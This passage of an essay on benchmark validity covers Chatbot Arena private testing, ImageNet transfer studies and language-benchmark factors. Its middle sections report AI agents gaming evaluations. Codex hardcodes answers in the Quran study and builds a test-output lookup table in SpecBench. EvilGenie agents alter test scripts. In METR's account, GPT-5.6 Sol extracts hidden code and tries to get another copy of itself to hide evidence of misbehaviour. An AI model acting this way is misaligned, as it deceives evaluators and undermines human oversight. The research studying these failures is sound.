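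The remedy requires permission to fine-tune every model, which companies don't always give. It also measures only how good each model becomes after training for the task. Someone who wants to use a model without fine-tuning it may reasonably prefer the one that has already been trained for the task.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how training on data similar to a test affects scores. They fine-tuned models on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks.

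The site's organisers, Arena, objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues had noted a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and those on the site. But that correlation was across ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about practice in general than about the site's ranking.

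### Twenty-seven private versions on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate players' strength from wins and losses. If ties are left out, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores, s_A and s_B:

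P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels and see the scores before they choose what to release. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such entries from Meta on the main leaderboard, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

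The researchers entered the same model twice on the live site to show how much luck alone can add to the best of several scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

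The two sides disagree about how much companies gain in practice. Singh and colleagues gave two conflicting figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. A rough calculation supports this order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

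Arena's estimate covers only the gain from luck, but Meta's 27 models presumably weren't identical, and more votes don't erase real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena thinks it is good that developers can find the version people prefer, and it is if the votes measure what users need. If visitors tend to vote for longer or friendlier answers, choosing among 27 versions by their votes will raise the score more than it improves the model's ability.

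Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, raised another objection to the organisers' first response. If companies can hide their weaker scores, they have a reason to keep entering versions, and the public learns less about how well their development is going.

The fairness of private testing is also disputed. Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It added that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

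In a September 2025 policy, the organisers, then called LMArena (2025), kept private testing open to everyone. They now mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. These votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but companies still don't have to reveal the scores of versions they drop.

### Hardcoded answers in the Quran study

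A research agent can raise its score more crudely, by writing answers into the program it is supposed to improve. Askarbekuly and colleagues encountered this unexpectedly in 2026, when they applied Karpathy's loop to Quran recitations.

The data were speech-recognition transcripts of 258 recordings that learners had sent to a memorisation service. The agent's program had to name the verses in each transcript, assign every word to its verse, and reject the four recordings that weren't recitations. The score was the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, so lower was better. An empty program that rejected everything scored 2.0.

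The researchers compared two commercial programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three runs each. Every run started from the same empty program, with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. In this first study, the agents developed their programs on the same recordings used for the final score, and after each experiment they received a report with the correct verse numbers for the cases they had got wrong.

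| Run | Best score | Experiments | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

On average, Codex's error was less than a tenth of Claude Code's, though all six runs arrived at the same general method. Their programs standardised the spelling, used short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the text of the Quran. After 13 experiments, when the longest Claude Code runs stopped, the Codex runs were only modestly ahead, with errors of 0.026 to 0.044.

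Codex gained the rest of its lead in later experiments by writing special cases for individual failures. One of its programs paired the words of a single garbled transcript with the matching verse number. Two Codex runs scored better than the official answers would have (about 0.008), which was possible because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent. Claude Code refused to write special cases and described its remaining failures as unwinnable.

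The instructions did not forbid what Codex did. They told the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good programs, but a memorised answer improves the score, so that rule never applied.

The last column of the table is only a rough measure of memorisation. Verse numbers in this dataset have six digits, so the researchers counted the different six-digit numbers in each final program. The count includes numbers that had a legitimate use and misses special cases that contain no verse number, such as a rule in the third Codex program that depended on certain words being absent from a transcript.

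### After four changes to the setup

For a second study, the researchers changed the setup in four ways:

1. They divided the recordings into 151 for development and 107 held-out ones, which they used to score each final program themselves.
2. They removed the correct verse numbers from the failure reports.
3. They told both agents that held-out recordings existed and that memorised answers wouldn't help on them.
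4. They gave each run a fresh copy of the files, with no access to earlier runs.

Codex's final programs no longer contained hardcoded verse numbers. The table shows the errors, and its last column excludes the task of rejecting recordings that weren't recitations.

| Run | Development error | Held-out error | Held-out error, naming and splitting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
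| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121 on the main tasks, naming and splitting verses. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite after seeing the memorised answers in the first study. Two Codex runs still pushed their development error close to zero. Most of that extra gain didn't carry over to the held-out recordings, but it didn't make results there worse.

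Codex did worse on the full score, averaging 0.251 against 0.121. The difference comes from one mistake by the second Codex program, which accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The held-out set contained only two such recordings, so the mistake added 0.5 to the program's error.

The same recording affects another of the study's results. The researchers had predicted that Codex would lose more than Claude Code between development and held-out data, and they report that its average loss was 4.5 times as large. Without the rejection task, the losses are nearly equal, at 0.064 and 0.052.

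Three runs per agent are too few to show that either is better. Six results can fall into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if all three of a given agent's runs beat all three of the other's, that would happen by chance one time in 20. On naming and splitting, Claude Code's best run beat two of the three Codex runs, and a result at least this favourable to Codex would occur by chance one time in five. The agents differed much more in hardcoding, but that result comes from one task and one version of each agent.

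Because the researchers made all four changes at once, they can't tell which one stopped the memorisation. In their conclusion they credit the warning about held-out data, but in their analysis they credit only the combination of changes. The analysis is more convincing, because Codex had been memorising the verse numbers printed in the failure reports, and removing those numbers might have been enough without any warning. An experiment that changed only the warning would settle this.

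The best program from the second study now runs in the researchers' service. Its held-out error was 0.079, versus 0.760 for the hand-built program it replaced. Most of that gap again comes from the rejection task, where the old program got one of the two cases wrong. On naming and splitting alone, the old program's error was 0.26, about three times the new program's. The researchers chose the new program by its held-out score, which biases the comparison slightly in its favor, but they had also tuned the old program on about 20 of these recordings. The loop produced a useful method, though the first study's scores had exaggerated how much better one agent's method was.

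### SpecBench and EvilGenie

Larger programming tasks leave more room to pass the tests without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such tasks, from a small text parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required.

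In one run, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. It first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure, AIDE, rejected the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score. Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which developed AIDE, so they had little to gain from reporting this.

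Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in a database program that passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden results "reward hacking", but code whose features don't work together is closer to unfinished work than to gaming the tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

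*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested more directly for deliberate gaming. It gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing script, so the agents could copy the answers or alter the tests. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Codex hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never did so, but it changed the testing script once. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, Codex hardcoded answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

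Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large, which suggests that agents hardcode mainly when they can't pass legitimately. Claude Code hardcoded slightly more often than Codex on the fair problems, while the Quran study, which used newer models, found the reverse. So neither study supports a general claim about which company's agents cheat more.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

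In June 2026, METR (2026), an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models, but could not get a usable score because of gaming. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same agent setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

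| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task properly. The true figure probably lies between the score that counts every such attempt as a failure and the score that counts them all as successes. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

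METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

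### Which safeguards worked

Held-out data were the most reliable protection against memorised answers, because those answers are useless on new cases. Such data completely exposed the false compiler, but they are weaker against rules that fit a pattern in the tests without solving the problem. In EvilGenie, three of Claude Code's programs relied on such rules and passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because the tests did not cover the cases where the rules fail. A model's shortcut can go undetected on an ordinary test set for the same reason.

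Hidden tests also have to be out of the agent's reach. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. Askarbekuly and colleagues had similar trouble while preparing their second study. One Codex run used the shared version history to read the logs of earlier runs and a program that Claude Code was still writing. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the affected runs from the second study and gave every new run a separate copy of the files. This closed the known routes, but memory features and account settings can still carry information between runs if nobody checks them.

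Adding visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents some tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. An agent can learn from more tests what is missing, but that doesn't help if it can't build the missing part. It can also memorise the additional answers.

Asking an agent to review its own work was no more dependable. In an earlier study by the same team, agents tried to make small programs for graphics processors run faster, and 78.5% of the attempts improved the visible measure without improving the real one. Telling the agents to stop after every apparent gain and consider whether they were exploiting the test lowered that share to 59.1%, but on a different set of problems the same instruction raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%.

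Having another language model read the finished program worked better in EvilGenie. On the problems with fair tests, a judge based on GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. Gabor and colleagues reviewed by hand nearly all the programs that some check had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so they could have missed gaming that no check flagged. They also expect judges to do worse on large programs with less clearly defined goals.

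Judges and human reviewers can only act on what they can see. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and tests before release could not rule that out.

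## Whether ImageNet gains carried over to other image tasks

ImageNet's categories include 118 breeds of dog, but most people who used ImageNet networks had other uses for them, such as finding tumours, counting wild animals or mapping farmland. ImageNet progress helped them only if it carried over to their own images. "Carried over" can refer to several different claims, and researchers sometimes cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

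### Scores, rankings and gains

Suppose three networks score 70%, 75% and 80% on ImageNet. If scores carry over, the networks will get about the same percentages on another dataset. If rankings carry over, they will rank in the same order, whatever their percentages. If gains carry over, a network that is ten points better on ImageNet will also be substantially better on the other dataset.

Networks can keep their ImageNet ranking on another task even when most of the gain doesn't carry over. If the three networks score 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.2% at recognising leaf diseases, their order is unchanged and the correlation with ImageNet is perfect, but the best network is only 0.2 points better than the worst, compared with 10 points on ImageNet. The slope of a line through the results measures how much of the gain carries over, which here is 0.2/10 = 0.02 points on leaves for each point on ImageNet.

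Whether the gains carry over also depends on what the user takes from ImageNet. The user can apply a trained network unchanged, which works only if the new pictures belong to the same classes. They can also fine-tune the network on pictures from the new task, or take only the architecture and train it from scratch.

### Trained networks on shifted data

Scores did not carry over even when the task stayed the same. ImageNet networks lost accuracy on the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, and far more on ObjectNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) recreated ImageNet by searching a huge collection of web pictures for matching captions. Their pictures varied much more within each class than the originals, and networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

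Rankings and gains carried over much better. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to deep networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight-line fit explains.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
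|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

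The lines are this straight only when accuracy is plotted as z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the step from 50% to 84% is about as large as the step from 84% to 98%. Even along a straight line, then, a one-point gain on familiar data can correspond to gains of different sizes on shifted data.

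On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the same line relating its score on familiar pictures to its score on shifted ones. Researchers who raised the first score in any of these ways could expect the second to rise too.

In one medical task the relationship did not hold. Models learned to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and then classified samples from another hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.

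Miller's experiments always kept the same classes or the same kind of task, so they can't show whether a better ImageNet network helps with a different kind of task. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) has the same limit. It tests whether small ImageNet gains carry over for networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, but its test sets are variants of ImageNet, including sketches without colour or texture.

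### Twelve datasets from the web

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies of 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 other image datasets, including food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. The table gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average performance on these datasets.

| How the researchers used the network | Correlation |
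|---|---|
| Kept it fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned the whole network | 0.96 |
| Trained the architecture from scratch | 0.55 |
| Kept it fixed, using publicly released versions | 0.37 |

Averaging over 12 datasets hides some differences between them. *LOVM* (2023), which predicts from text alone how vision models will rank on a dataset, found that a fixed ImageNet ranking does not capture how the order of models changes from one dataset to the next.

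The first and last rows differ because Kornblith and his co-authors retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings, whereas the settings for the public versions varied. They traced the damage on the other datasets to four training choices, including label smoothing, which discourages a network from being fully certain of its answers. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but for fixed networks, their combined effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the worst and best ImageNet networks.

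Several of these choices slightly raised ImageNet accuracy, so researchers trying to improve their scores had a reason to adopt them and couldn't see the harm from those scores. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the harm.

When the researchers trained the architectures from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29, and not statistically significant, on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images. The results don't show whether better architectures help little on small datasets or whether training noise hides their advantage.

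Pretraining on ImageNet did not always improve final accuracy by much. One of the best networks scored 93.3% on car photographs with pretraining and 92.7% without it, and 89.0% and 88.8% on aircraft. But pretrained networks reached comparable accuracy in about one-seventeenth as many training steps, on average across the datasets. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the field had not, in a broad sense, overfitted to ImageNet.

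### ImageNot

The datasets in Kornblith's study still resembled ImageNet in many ways. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, therefore built a deliberately different dataset of similar size. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, but shares no class with ImageNet. A program selected the pictures by their captions, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to identify which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

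The researchers trained nine architectures, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. They expected a particular ranking and could have kept adjusting the settings until it appeared. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget.

The nine architectures finished in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. There are 362,880 possible orders, so this can't be a coincidence, although the order of architectures with nearly equal scores may be partly luck. Accuracy was lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

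Salaudeen and Hardt report that the gains also carried over almost perfectly. They divided each architecture's accuracy by AlexNet's and found a slope of 1.01 between the ratios on the two datasets. The best architecture was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

Other measures make the gains look less equal. The best architecture gained 28 percentage points over AlexNet on ImageNet and about 20 on ImageNot. It removed nearly two-thirds of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet but only a third on ImageNot, where some of the counted errors come from wrong labels that no better network could fix. The gain on ImageNot was large by all of these measures, but it matches the gain on ImageNet only when expressed as a ratio of accuracies.

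The paper suggests that a contest on ImageNot could have produced the same improvements as ImageNet did. Its results support the claim that such a contest would have ranked these nine architectures in the same order, but they don't show that researchers competing in it would have invented them. The study also used architectures that had become popular and influential, which favours ideas already proved useful in many places. Designs that did well on ImageNet and then disappeared would be a harder test.

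### Six practical datasets

The strongest evidence against carry-over comes from a later study by Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They chose six tasks for which experts had collected pictures for a specific application. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks on each task and tried 60 combinations of training settings for every network.

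The table shows four of the networks, with their ImageNet accuracy in brackets. The VGG-16 design dates from 2014, but the version here adds batch normalisation, a later improvement. The last column gives the slope for the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet. Three tasks use accuracy and the others use metrics better suited to them, all scaled so that 100 is a perfect score.

| Task | AlexNet (56.5%) | VGG-16 (73.4%) | EfficientNet B4 (83.4%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (82.5%) | Slope |
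|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 63.6 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 88.4 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope pictures | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 92.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 82.6 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 97.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 0.00 |

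Multiplying the slope by an ImageNet gain gives the expected gain on the task. For cassava leaves, ten more points on ImageNet bring

0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points

A ten-point improvement on ImageNet brings an expected gain of about 0.2 points on cassava leaf pictures, or about nine more correct answers on the evaluation set of 4,279. The standard error of a single score is about 0.5 points, more than twice the expected gain. At this rate, one extra point on cassava leaves would require 50 more points on ImageNet, and a network at 70% has only 30 left to gain. The same ten-point improvement on ImageNet brings 1.1 points on camera-trap pictures and 2.9 on protein images.

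EfficientNet B4 scores exactly ten points higher than the older VGG-16 on ImageNet, but it did worse on four of the six tasks. ConvNeXt-tiny beat VGG-16 on all six, although its ImageNet score is lower than EfficientNet B4's. Some recent architectures were therefore better for practical work, but one couldn't tell which from their ImageNet scores.

Rankings carried over only partly. Across all 19 networks, the rank correlation with ImageNet ranged from 0.30 for eye disease to 0.77 for skin cancer. The weakest networks did badly on almost every task, which raised these correlations somewhat.

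With only 14 networks, the slopes are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.15 for the cassava leaf slope, so a ten-point gain on ImageNet could mean a change of between −1 and +1.5 points on that task. The protein slope depends heavily on three vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches and did poorly on this task. Without them, the slope falls from 0.29 to 0.12. The study is good evidence that late ImageNet gains shrank greatly on these tasks, but it can't establish that they disappeared.

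### Whether the tasks had room for improvement

A flat line could also mean that the networks had already reached the best score the data allow. This is likely for the satellite pictures, where most of the 19 networks scored above 99%. It is a weaker explanation for the other results, because four of the tasks came from Kaggle contests in which entrants had found ways to score higher.

In the eye-disease contest, the winning team scored 93.6 on the private leaderboard with a combination of networks. Fang and colleagues entered their own networks and improved them by at least three points with larger pictures, extra training data and more varied augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). After these changes, ResNet-50 scored 89.6. The larger ResNet-152 does better on ImageNet but scored 89.0 here, so the better ImageNet architecture didn't bring them closer to the winning score.

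The winner of the cassava contest independently found much the same pattern. EfficientNet B4 scored 89.5% on the private leaderboard, and MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, scored 89.4%. The winner's combination of networks reached 91.3%.

Fang's team also checked whether their procedure had caused the weak relationship between ImageNet accuracy and results on the practical tasks. They repeated it on CIFAR-10 and found the strong relationship that Kornblith had reported. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the small number of classes in the practical tasks can't be the main reason either. The training sets in the two studies were similar in size, and a network's parameter count predicted its practical results no better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

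Better pretraining may help more than a better architecture. The strongest version of CLIP that Fang and colleagues tested beat all 19 ImageNet networks on all six tasks, scoring 83.2% on camera-trap pictures. But that version was also large and used higher-resolution pictures. When they compared networks of the same design, pretraining on CLIP's broader data helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

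### Why the studies disagree

The gains from the weakest to the middling networks carried over to almost every task. From AlexNet to VGG-16, accuracy rose by 17 points on ImageNet, and scores on the practical tasks rose by 1 to 29 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that early advances, such as training large networks on graphics processors, were useful for most image tasks, while later ones may have been more specific to ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a similar change when it rescored networks with corrected labels. The new scores closely followed the original ones in the weaker half of the networks, but less closely in the stronger half.

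Several networks below the 70% threshold are small designs from 2016 to 2019, though, so the threshold doesn't cleanly separate early work from late work. Timing also can't explain the high correlations in Kornblith's study, because all 16 of its networks were above 70%.

Fang's preferred explanation is the source of the pictures. Like ImageNet, all 12 datasets in Kornblith's study came from the web, mostly through search engines or Flickr. A network that gets better at the typical views people post online may improve on many web datasets without improving on microscope slides. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in its classes and labelling, but also comes from the web.

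This also limits Freiesleben and Zezulka's conclusion that ImageNet supports claims about how image classifiers rank in general but not about their absolute accuracy. Their evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from web datasets, including Kornblith's and ImageNot, and they do not discuss Fang's results.

The source of the pictures is only a plausible explanation, because none of these studies varied the source alone. The results fit poorly with the simpler explanation that gains fade as pictures look less like ImageNet. By a standard measure of statistical distance, the aircraft photographs in Kornblith's study are further from ImageNet than three of the six practical datasets. The protein pictures are the furthest of all, yet they had the steepest slope.

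Studies that trained networks from scratch disagree on whether ImageNet rankings carry over. Nine architectures kept their ImageNet order on ImageNot, whereas Kornblith found only a weak relationship on small datasets. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2021 study by Tuggener and others trained 500 architectures from scratch on another varied group of datasets and found a poor correlation with ImageNet accuracy, though fine-tuning improved it. A stable ranking was more likely on ImageNot because it had a million pictures and the famous designs tested on it varied widely in accuracy. Training the same nine architectures on a million microscope or satellite pictures would help separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of where the pictures come from.

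Fang's study can't show how the architectures would compare without pretraining, because it fine-tuned every network from ImageNet weights. A newer architecture might be better for cassava leaves but start from weights that suit the task less well.

The six practical tasks had something in common that ImageNet accuracy didn't capture. On five of them, a network's average score on the other five tasks helped predict its result even after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy added information to that average on only two tasks. Fang and colleagues therefore propose the average across all six as a benchmark. Larger networks raised scores on web pictures, but the researchers expect different changes, such as better augmentation, to raise this average.

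## Whether language benchmark gains became useful abilities

Early pretrained language models, like ImageNet networks, needed fine-tuning before they could do a new task. Teams that entered GLUE with BERT in 2018 fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the benchmark's tasks, so the copy trained to classify film reviews could not determine whether one sentence followed from another.

Later models did not need this step. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt a task from a written instruction and a few examples, without further training. Models trained to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

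Researchers can now test a single model on dozens of benchmarks, so they can check whether gains on one come with gains on others. Finding out whether those gains help anyone with real work requires evidence from outside the benchmarks.

### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

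Researchers often summarise correlations between benchmark scores with a common factor, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Psychologists have studied human test scores in a similar way since 1904, and a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reported 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI used only benchmarks created since 2023 and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation.

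Scores on different tests correlate partly because models improve over time. Suppose 2023 models score about 30% on both a law test and a maths test, and 2025 models score about 80% on both. Scores on the two tests will correlate strongly across all the models, even if law and maths skills are unrelated among models from the same year. The models also learn from overlapping web text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known tests.

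Krakauer therefore repeated the analysis within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. He suggests that models had begun to specialise, though he treats the result as provisional. Four models are too few to support even a provisional conclusion, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would produce a first factor that accounts for a little over 60% of the variation on average.

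### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If scores rise together, one number can summarise them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

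A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores, which cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both, so the scale can continue after a benchmark saturates. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

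Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. Some of their prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, for example, as did Google's Gemini models on a benchmark that uses pictures. A specialised model can get a low index score even if it is excellent at its speciality, and a developer that trains for particular benchmarks can get an inflated score.

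### Broad gains and useful gains

A strong common factor is good evidence that progress was broad. If models had improved only on the tests developers trained them for, the correlations between scores would be much weaker. But Epoch AI points out that the factor could come either from one underlying ability that improves everything or from developers working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them.

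Epoch found slight evidence for the second possibility. After removing the common factor, it found a weaker and only borderline significant one that separated Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at operating software and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. Which possibility is true still matters to anyone whose task no benchmark covers, because gains from many separate efforts might not extend to that task.

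Neither possibility makes the common factor a measure of usefulness. Most of the benchmarks behind it give the model a complete problem and score the answer automatically. A model that never asks for missing information loses no points on such tests, so adding more of them can't make this weakness lower its common factor. The units don't measure usefulness either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions.

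Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimate, which combines many benchmarks, explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This supports combining benchmarks, but time horizons are also based on models' success on a fixed set of test tasks. To learn how useful models are, researchers have to observe people trying to get something done.

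### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a model receives the code from before the repair and a report of the problem, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. An automatic grader runs tests that should pass once the problem is repaired, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. Some of these tests are flawed, and even sound tests omit the review that happens in a real project, where a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

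For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch. METR asked them to judge as they normally would, but not to count a lack of new tests against a patch.

Roughly 56% of the models' attempts passed the grader, but the maintainers accepted only about 21% of all attempts. METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted just 68%. Dividing the models' 21% by this rate, to allow for disagreement between reviewers, raises it to about 31%. After this adjustment, METR puts the average gap between grader and maintainers at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so maintainers would reject about half of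 the patches that pass the grader.

Some rejected patches ignored the project's coding standards. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they had passed every test.

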